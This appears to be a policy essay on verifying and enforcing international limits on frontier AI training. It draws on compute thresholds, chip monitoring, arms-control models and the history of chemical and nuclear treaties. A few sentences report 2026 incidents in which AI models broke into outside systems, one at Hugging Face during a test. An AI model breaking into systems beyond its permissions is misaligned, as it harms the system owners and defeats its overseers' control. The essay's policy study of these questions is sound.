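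Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and from papers that researchers post online, so Matthew Barnett concluded in 2023 that stopping it would take worldwide monitoring and policing of what is ordinarily free speech. The United States tried something similar with cryptography in the 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution.

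A licence for the most capable models can rely on the lightest surveillance arrangement for longer than a cap can, because the regulator may let the threshold rise with the industry. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly had large models in mind, and *Pause For Thought* reports some agreement that a pause would leave smaller models alone or put them before a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, which also makes the frontier easier to watch. However, models behind the frontier improve too, and within a few years an unmonitored cluster could produce models that only the leading developers can produce now. That is tolerable if the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from an ability that would let anyone make a plague.

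### The civil-liberties objection

Arguing against an indefinite pause, Barnett cited an estimate implying that about 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. He put the cost of that much computing at about $1 million in 2023. He expected that even if a worldwide ban on chip-making raised the cost tenfold, ordinary progress in hardware would bring it back down within about a decade. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades.

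He feared that a temporary pause would become a lasting one, and pointed to Germany as a precedent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its older nuclear reactors, which became part of a complete withdrawal from nuclear power. A pause that ends only when AI developers prove their systems safe could easily become lasting too, since nobody knows how to prove that.

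Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose puts the two dangers on the same level, calling permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe in its own right. Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how likely these outcomes are, which principles of civil liberty can't settle.

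Quintin Pope worried that AI adds to governments' power. A police force would need a great many people to read everyone's messages, but a language model can do it cheaply, and Pope thought the models of 2023 were already good enough. Officials could use the same technology to enforce a ban on AI research. Pope didn't assume that every rule concentrates power, because a pause that covered all the leading laboratories would let others catch up, although one that covered only half of them would strengthen the rest.

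In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objects to licensing as well as to pauses. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that can't be used for harm, just as nobody can make a pen or a computer that can't. A regulator who wants safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people with full access would gain an enormous advantage, and others would try to join them by bribery, theft or spending the roughly $100 million that Howard thought a training run would cost. He adds that the board issuing the licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

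Howard prefers rules on how people use AI. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and governments would protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, instead of restricting computers. These rules would be much less intrusive, but they would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the argument at the international level in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He considers a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He also thinks a pause would be futile because many countries would never give up abilities their adversaries were developing. He would rely on continuous talks among governments, developers and professional bodies, and on informal standards.

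In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. He argues that a few people in any large population would use it, so civilisation could survive only by stopping each of them beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends what it records to a computer for analysis. If suspicious activity continues after a warning, officers intervene. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He thinks a sufficiently cheap and destructive invention would justify surveillance on that scale, but he does not recommend building the system now and acknowledges that a despot could misuse it.

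Bostrom's argument covers technologies that are both catastrophic and cheap. Training a frontier model is still expensive, so even someone who accepts the argument has no reason yet to monitor anything smaller than a data centre. Bostrom and Barnett agree that the case for the collar gets stronger as training gets cheaper, but they disagree about whether the surveillance would do more harm than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

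### Whether monitoring chips spares everyone else

Supporters of limits reply that monitoring could cover only a small number of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit's paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out such a scheme. Chips in data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Other inspectors would track the supply of chips. The scheme would not monitor consumer devices. Shavit wrote that enforcing rules on all hardware would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he considered unacceptable.

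Howard quotes this sentence and replies that the policing would be necessary anyway. Gaming computers contain chips that can train AI, and in 2023 Howard believed they together had more computing power than all the machines used for AI. Volunteers could connect them over the internet, as they have done to study proteins and search for alien radio signals.

Shavit seems right about high limits and Howard about low ones. A good gaming card performs about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second. If slow home connections keep it to 10% of that, a million cards would need about ten weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. A campaign to recruit a million volunteers for an illegal training run could hardly stay secret, so inspectors could ignore home computers at that limit. At 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 cards would be enough in the same time, and a determined online community might manage to assemble them quietly. In 2024 the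 start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report. Those computers used data-centre chips, but the methods for linking distant computers keep improving.

Chip monitoring affects few people if the limit on training compute is high, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would extend it to university departments. It does not help stop research, because a chip cannot record what two scientists write on a whiteboard. Governments might also later use the monitoring for other purposes, since a chip that can report an illegal training run could probably report other uses if someone changed its software. The law that sets up the monitoring would need to forbid this, and outsiders would need a way to check that governments comply.

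### Why a state that obeys may still refuse inspectors

Rival governments would still have reason to object to inspections even if no private citizen lost any privacy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere they want because the inspectors would see too much. Arms races are very expensive, and two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to stop. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, since a state could prove its good faith by giving inspectors full access.

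In their model, state A offers concessions to state B if B agrees not to arm, and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. In each period B can make a secret effort to arm, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails, A still detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, B will keep the agreement only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict or arms race, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. G is what B gains by becoming newly armed. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

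Suppose the states are dividing 100 units of value. A conflict would destroy 10 and leave A with 70 and B with 20. New weapons would raise B's share to 80, so G is 60. An attempt to arm costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. The right side is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. If A has that chance with satellites and spies alone, the states can make a deal without inspectors. If A's chance is only 20%, B has to let inspectors in.

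A can also learn from inspections where to strike. Suppose inspections would raise the chance of detection to 50%, which is enough. A deal would still be possible if they also raised A's prospects in a conflict from 70 to 73, but not if they raised them to 78. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 to B. An agreement must give each side at least what it could get by walking away, so with 100 units to share, A's prospects can rise to about 74. Above that, A would gain more by using what its inspectors had learned to attack than by honouring the agreement, and B, knowing this, would never let them in.

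In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would be possible however much B stood to gain by cheating, though a larger gain would require A to monitor better. This result bears on AI because Belrose and Robert Trager both thought that AI's value makes restraint unlikely.

The model, however, treats arming as pure waste, whereas AI training also produces medicines, software and profits. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that governments between the world wars could have made limits on tanks easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, but that this would have done far too much economic harm. They say their model does not cover such bargains. A ban on all large training runs would likewise be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but governments will accept the economic harm only if they think AI dangerous enough.

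The historical evidence is strongest where the same governments accepted one limit and refused another. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers agreed to restrict battleships, which take years to build and are nearly impossible to hide from spies. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies their forces had, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

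In the most troubling case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. The CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a government that closed a data centre to inspectors might be hiding an illegal training run or only unrelated intelligence work, and its rivals might be unable to tell which.

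### Telling uses apart, and keeping them apart

Inspecting some technologies exposes more than inspecting others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used.

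| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties, the first without inspectors | Warships, tanks and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no working agreements |

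A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles from similar pads with the same rockets. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre, and the two sides agreed on their first limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the silos, but both probably helped.

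Chemicals for civilian and military use are hard to tell apart, and industry uses chemicals everywhere. But chemical weapons are a small part of any army, so armies had less to hide from inspectors. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets, and managed access, which lets a site limit what inspectors see, was a workable answer. Inspecting a data centre could expose both commercial and intelligence secrets, because the same chips might serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day.

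Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian AI will look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, but violations would then be discovered only after the damage. Their view seems too pessimistic for a training limit, which applies to militaries and companies alike. Inspectors need to know only how large a training run is, not what the model is for. Their point about exposure still holds, because inspectors who measure the run may learn a great deal about the rest of the facility.

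### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a scientist. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained after instrument readings, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Neither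 figure is reassuring, and a government that saw every inspector as a spy would dislike three visits nearly as much as seven.

The two sides also disagreed about the treaty's wording and how inspections would work. They dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have required visits, and the treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout declined, but the superpowers later carried out more than 1,000 underground tests. An AI treaty that covered only very large data centres would be a similar compromise. Governments could verify it with little intrusion, but some of the work would move to smaller sites.

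### The missing biological inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and from 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol to create some. Under the draft, governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits, and accepted investigations when others suspected them of cheating. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk, and would still do little to catch cheats.

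In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the American complaint was that inspections would reveal too little about compliance and too much about other things. Daley points out that ordinary politics also contributed, including a dispute over export controls. But biology made the politics harder, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the rooms around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

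Satellites can find a large data centre, as they can a missile silo, because it is big and fixed. But the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work, as in a biology laboratory. To measure a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how the operator has connected them and how busy they are. A rival could also use the answers to work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

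Which comparison fits better depends on how high the limit is. If it is 10^26 FLOP, training above it requires an industrial site. Governments could keep secret work in separate data centres too small to reach the limit quickly. One with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months, so inspectors might accept checking its electricity supply from outside, provided that nobody linked several such sites together. If the limit is 10^22 FLOP, any office building could hide a violation, and inspectors would face the same difficulty as someone searching for a fermenter. Lowering the limit therefore worsens both the security problem and the civil-liberties problem.

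### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley thinks it is only half true that better technology will solve this by letting states see more while intruding less. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a threshold and let each other monitor it. A government that fears what the monitoring data will reveal supplies less of it, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. This requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of what the data will reveal.

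AI speeds up this cycle. An analyst with good software can combine a data centre's reports with its power use, satellite images and job advertisements, and work out when a laboratory's next model is due. Governments can also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems. A state deciding what data to disclose therefore has to guess what its rival's future AI could extract from it.

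Opponents of an agreement can also exploit honest uncertainty about whether it can be verified. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground much less. Supporters of a ban stressed how difficult it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret, while opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheater. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue the same way, presenting every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

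Daley's cycle is a prediction, and at least one Cold War case contradicts it, because better technology made agreement easier by collecting less information. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor at the Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles built there.

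AI monitoring needs a property Daley calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Suppose a device in a data centre reported how many operations the chips had spent on training each day. After a year, a rival could see when every large run began and ended. If the device instead compared the running total with the limit and reported only "below" or "above", a state that complied would report "below" every day, and its rival would learn only that it was complying.

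Both sides would have to trust the device. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency faced this problem between 1996 and 2002, when they developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. The equipment kept its measurements behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light. The host country worried that it might contain a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worried that it might contain a hidden switch to turn the light green. No treaty has used the equipment. A device that could determine what thousands of AI chips were doing would be far more complicated, and so harder for either side to examine. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether a whole system could resist a hostile state is still conjecture.

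Daley would have the two countries test such systems together before they negotiate. A panel that both trust would try to defeat the systems and publish how uncertain the results are. A precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for a programme of that length, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests by laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and security specialists. These rounds could begin separately in each country or through unofficial contacts.

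## Why states gave up chemical weapons, and whether the same reasons apply to AI

Nearly all states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, even though states usually refuse inspections as intrusive as the CWC's. If they joined because chemical weapons had become useless, the treaty is a poor precedent for limiting AI, which governments value. But states might accept limits on a useful technology too if they joined because people had come to find chemical weapons unacceptable.

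### Why modern armies have little use for gas

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), on his blog ACOUP, that well-equipped armies gave up gas because high explosives do more damage for the money. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway, where conditions were almost ideal for an attacker, and killed 12 people. An army would need tonnes of it to kill on a large scale on a battlefield. Soldiers can also be protected from gas cheaply, whereas no suit can stop a one-tonne bomb. At the prices Devereaux found, a mask and suit cost about $500 per soldier, less than a rifle.

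Gas also hinders a fast-moving army. The strongest armies since the Second World War have fought by hiding from enemy fire and moving quickly around enemy positions. Mustard gas lingers on the ground they want to cross. Sarin disperses faster, but it is expensive and degrades in storage. To fight by hiding and moving quickly, an army needs costly equipment, long training and junior officers whom the government trusts to act alone. An army without these may still want gas, especially against opponents who have no masks. Iraq turned to it in the 1980s after its offensive against Iran failed, partly to stop mass attacks by Iranian infantry, some of whom had no rifles.

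Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States, Russia, China and India all joined the CWC, but none of them joined the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, weapons their armies expect to need. Later events support him. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia, but all five stayed in the CWC.

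Nuclear weapons made gas even less valuable to the strongest states. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) observes that by the time of the CWC, major powers with nuclear weapons considered chemical ones redundant.

### The case for a taboo

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that armies avoided gas largely because governments and the public had come to see it as a forbidden kind of weapon. They reject the explanation that gas was useless, pointing out that military experts never agreed that it was and often judged it favourably.

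The earliest recorded ban on poisoned weapons is in a Hindu legal text more than 2,000 years old, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price starts the modern history at The Hague in 1899, when the great powers banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. The ban did not prevent Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Germany used canisters, which the wording technically allowed, as Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

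Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but states could still make and store it, and several reserved the right to retaliate with it. The United States signed, but the American chemical industry and the army's chemical branch lobbied against the protocol, and the country did not ratify it until 1975.

The Pacific war is the hardest case for Devereaux. Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and tunnels, where Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective. They see no threat that Japan would have retaliated with gas, and the protocol did not legally bind the United States. But President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and American forces never did. Price and Tannenwald also cite the wars in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam, where one side could have used lethal gas and its opponents could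 not have responded with it. Their other example, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, is weaker because Devereaux thinks Soviet forces may have used gas there.

The usual explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War is fear of retaliation. Price and Tannenwald accept that this fear mattered, but ask why governments feared gas more than the firebombing they were already inflicting on each other's cities. They argue that governments already saw gas as a weapon that an enemy might refrain from using.

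Some people who obey a taboo may not believe in it. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, looked for such people using list experiments. Researchers show half the respondents a list of statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the added statement. Three such experiments found that 10% to 17% of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. A taboo can restrain such people as long as they expect others to condemn them. The taboo therefore depends on governments being willing to condemn violations, but the Reagan administration played down Iraq's gas attacks, according to the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*.

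| Case | If usefulness decides | If the taboo decides |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq uses gas in the 1980s | Expected: a struggling army against unprotected people | A violation that foreign governments largely tolerated |
| The United States does not use gas against Japan | Hard to explain | Expected |
| The superpowers keep huge stockpiles until the 1990s | Expected only if they still hoped to find a use for them | Possible: the taboo was against use, not possession |
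| Great powers ban gas but keep landmines | Expected | Hard to explain without a reason why mines cause less horror |

The two explanations seem to explain different decisions. The taboo helps explain why armies rarely used gas, but the largest owners still kept their stocks for 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. When they did destroy them, they gave up little militarily because the weapons had lost most of their value. Neither explanation accounts for the timing, since gas did not suddenly become less useful or more horrible between 1980 and 1990.

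### What changed between 1987 and 1997

The end of the Cold War explains much of the timing. In 1987 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the principle of short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush agreed that both countries would stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That agreement never took effect, because the CWC overtook it. But the two countries, which later declared about 94% of the world's chemical weapons, had already decided to destroy most of their stocks.

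In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 and called for a complete ban on chemical weapons.

The chemical industry, which had helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in Washington, supported the CWC. Its companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, and the discovery that Western firms had supplied Iraq had embarrassed them. From the late 1980s, governments and companies held trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors could check without exposing trade secrets. Because the CWC restricts trade with non-members, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

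The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Senators first removed a condition that would have kept the United States out until Russia joined. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified that November. It could not easily afford to destroy its weapons, so the United States contributed about $1 billion, and Germany, Britain, Canada and others also helped. Russia finished destroying them in 2017.

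Limits can therefore start before every capable state joins, contrary to the sceptics' second premise. Bush originally wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until all capable states joined, but he dropped this demand in 1991. The United States could take that risk because gas would have given a cheat little advantage against an army with masks and nuclear weapons. Going first would be riskier with AI if a cheat could gain a decisive lead.

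The two explanations also lead to different predictions about AI. If states gave up chemical weapons because they were of little use, governments will accept limits only on models they do not want. That could include a model nobody can control, but only if governments believe developers cannot make it controllable. If a taboo can restrain states, a limit could survive even when a government would gain by breaking it. But a taboo needs an act that people recognise and condemn, and a forbidden training run looks like ordinary work at a data centre. It would be easier to build a taboo against a use of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. The taboo on using gas came decades before the ban on owning it, so limits on AI models that depend on a taboo could also take decades.

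### How rivals limited a weapon they valued

Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but none of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has given them up. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their arsenals instead. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons are more valuable to them, with a political effect that no other weapon can match.

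The first caps came in 1972, when an agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers on each side. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, but the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. A companion treaty banned nationwide missile defences, so each country remained vulnerable to retaliation. An article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes the two missile forces as approximately equal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's own rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2026.

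Equal limits are easiest to accept when neither side loses its position by agreeing to them. But numerically equal limits can still favor one side. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article on the end of the Cold War, argues that START largely followed Washington's idea of a stable nuclear balance rather than Moscow's.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, which Albertson (2026) says left the treaty a "hollow shell". Shortly before it expired, Devyatkin (2026) warned in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* that an unrestrained arms race could follow. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the main obstacles to extending the treaty were the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. The United States was no longer satisfied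 with equal limits for itself and Russia once China was catching up.

An AI limit that began with the United States and China could face the same problem later. Albertson suggests that the next nuclear treaty focus on inspections and information exchange, without numerical limits. Governments could start similarly with AI by declaring their largest training runs before agreeing to cap them.

### What states received for staying non-nuclear

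Under the NPT, most members accept a permanent disadvantage. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to work towards disarmament. Each member also gains some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs. Several of the members most capable of building them, including West Germany and Japan, also had American military protection.

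The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members in areas such as radiotherapy and nuclear power. Carl Robichaud of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that most states value the agency for these "carrots". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. But the bargain is under strain. Perry World House reports that the NPT's 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document.

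Sharing technology can work even without inspections, according to a mathematical model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *IAEA Solution* (2022). An example with invented numbers shows why a country might race if technology isn't shared. Suppose a country that is behind gets 10 units of value if it stays out of the race and 100 if it catches up. Trying to catch up uses up 15 units and succeeds 30% of the time. The expected gain from trying is 0.3 × (100 − 10) − 15 = 12 units, so the country races.

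If the leader pays the country 50 to stay out but cannot check whether it does, the country takes the money and races anyway, because the gain from racing is still 12. If the leader instead shares enough technology to make staying out worth 60, the gain from racing falls to 0.3 × (100 − 60) − 15 = −3. The country then has no reason to race, so the leader does not need to inspect it.

Sharing the technology could also make catching up easier. If it raised the chance of success to 40%, the expected benefits of racing would again slightly outweigh the drawbacks. Stafford and Trager find that whether sharing works depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. An AI leader would do better to share finished medicines or supervised access to a model than the methods used to train it.

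### Whether a leader has ever signed away an advantage

Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under President Biden, considers an early AI agreement very unlikely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026), he argues that such an agreement would be unprecedented. He says that no two unequal states have ever agreed to control a critical technology in a way that ended the leader's overall advantage, or that held back the weaker state before it concluded that it had lost the race.

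The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample. Britain had had the world's largest navy for more than a century, and the United States was building a fleet that could have overtaken it, yet both accepted the same limit of 525,000 tons of battleships. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy accepted 175,000 each.

McGuire can reply that Britain was deeply in debt and could not have won a race with the United States. Japan's leaders also doubted they could outbuild the Americans, and they obtained a promise that Britain and the United States would not fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. But these replies don't explain why the United States, the country most likely to win, settled for equality. It did so largely because Congress did not want to pay for the ships.

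The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats the naval treaty as a warning, because a member can leave and build freely while its former partners remain bound. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Navies had also moved much of their competition to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. But the treaty limited battleships for almost 15 years, which would be a very long time for an AI agreement.

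The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, describes the plan that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have taken over American nuclear weapons, and no country could have built its own. The Soviet Union refused. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had any. The American offer weakens the first half of McGuire's rule, because a leader was willing to give up its advantage on certain terms, but the Soviet refusal supports the second half.

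President Nixon ended an advanced US biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required him to. This is a weaker counterexample, because the country had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones.

McGuire discusses the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. He attributes it to Gorbachev's conclusion that his country could not afford the arms race. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard the rule is to disprove, because whenever a weaker state signs, one can say that it must have given up hope of winning. Most of McGuire's evidence also comes from a single pair of rivals. It supports a claim that such agreements are rare, but it is not enough to show that an AI agreement is impossible.

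McGuire concludes that the United States should widen its lead until China prefers a deal to falling further behind. Some Cold War history fits this. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* notes that the 1972 missile defence treaty followed American spending on a defence system, and that the 1987 treaty followed the arrival of new American missiles in Europe. But this sequence doesn't establish that the spending and the missiles led to the treaties. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If so, China will try to avoid following the treaty he offers as a precedent.

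### The conditions applied to AI

Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for arms control into two groups. States must want an agreement, which depends on how a weapon's military value compares with the horror or instability it causes. The agreement must also be workable. Its rules must be clear, states must be able to follow them and check whether others do, and the number of states that need to agree must be small enough.

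| Condition | Chemical weapons around 1990 | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | Training frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for the strongest armies | Very high | High, but uncertain |
| Civilian value of what is limited | Almost none | Almost none | Very high |
| Shared horror or warning | First World War, Halabja | Hiroshima, Cuban Missile Crisis | Break-ins by AI models, but no mass deaths |
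| Industry's position | In favour | Little influence on the limits | Some leaders want to slow down |
| Parity between main rivals | Approximate | Approximate | United States ahead |
| Benefits to offer | Trade, help with destruction | Lower costs, less risk of war | Chips, access to models |
| States needed at first | Two with most of the stocks | Two | Probably two |

Of the reasons states gave up chemical weapons, low military value applies least to AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. A training limit would also delay models that could be used for medicine as well as war, whereas the CWC largely avoided harming civilian uses.

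A limit above the present frontier would be easier to accept, because no army or company would have to give up a model it already used. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed before armies depended on them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI before decisions made now restrict their choices. But few generals badly wanted nuclear weapons on the seabed, whereas many governments expect the next AI models to be decisive. A government unsure what a model will do may prefer to keep the option of building it.

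A warning event could make governments value safety more. McGuire argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and that within nine months the two governments had agreed on a crisis hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He somewhat overstates the contrast, since both had already signed the 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The crisis did not lead directly to limits on missiles, which came ten years later. An AI disaster might similarly produce emergency communication channels and bans on a few dangerous practices long before it produced a training cap.

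The incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into outside systems, were warnings, but they did not kill large numbers of people as gas did at Ypres and Halabja. In 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, asked CyberScoop whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe before agreeing on controls. Waiting would be especially dangerous if the first catastrophe came from an AI that nobody could stop.

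Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) write in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development after the break-ins. This support is more promising than one might expect, but chemical companies supported a treaty that left their main business alone, while a training limit would restrict what AI companies sell. AI companies may withdraw their support if they begin to lose customers because of a limit. Industry support also hasn't secured the US government's agreement. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September because he believed China would not join one.

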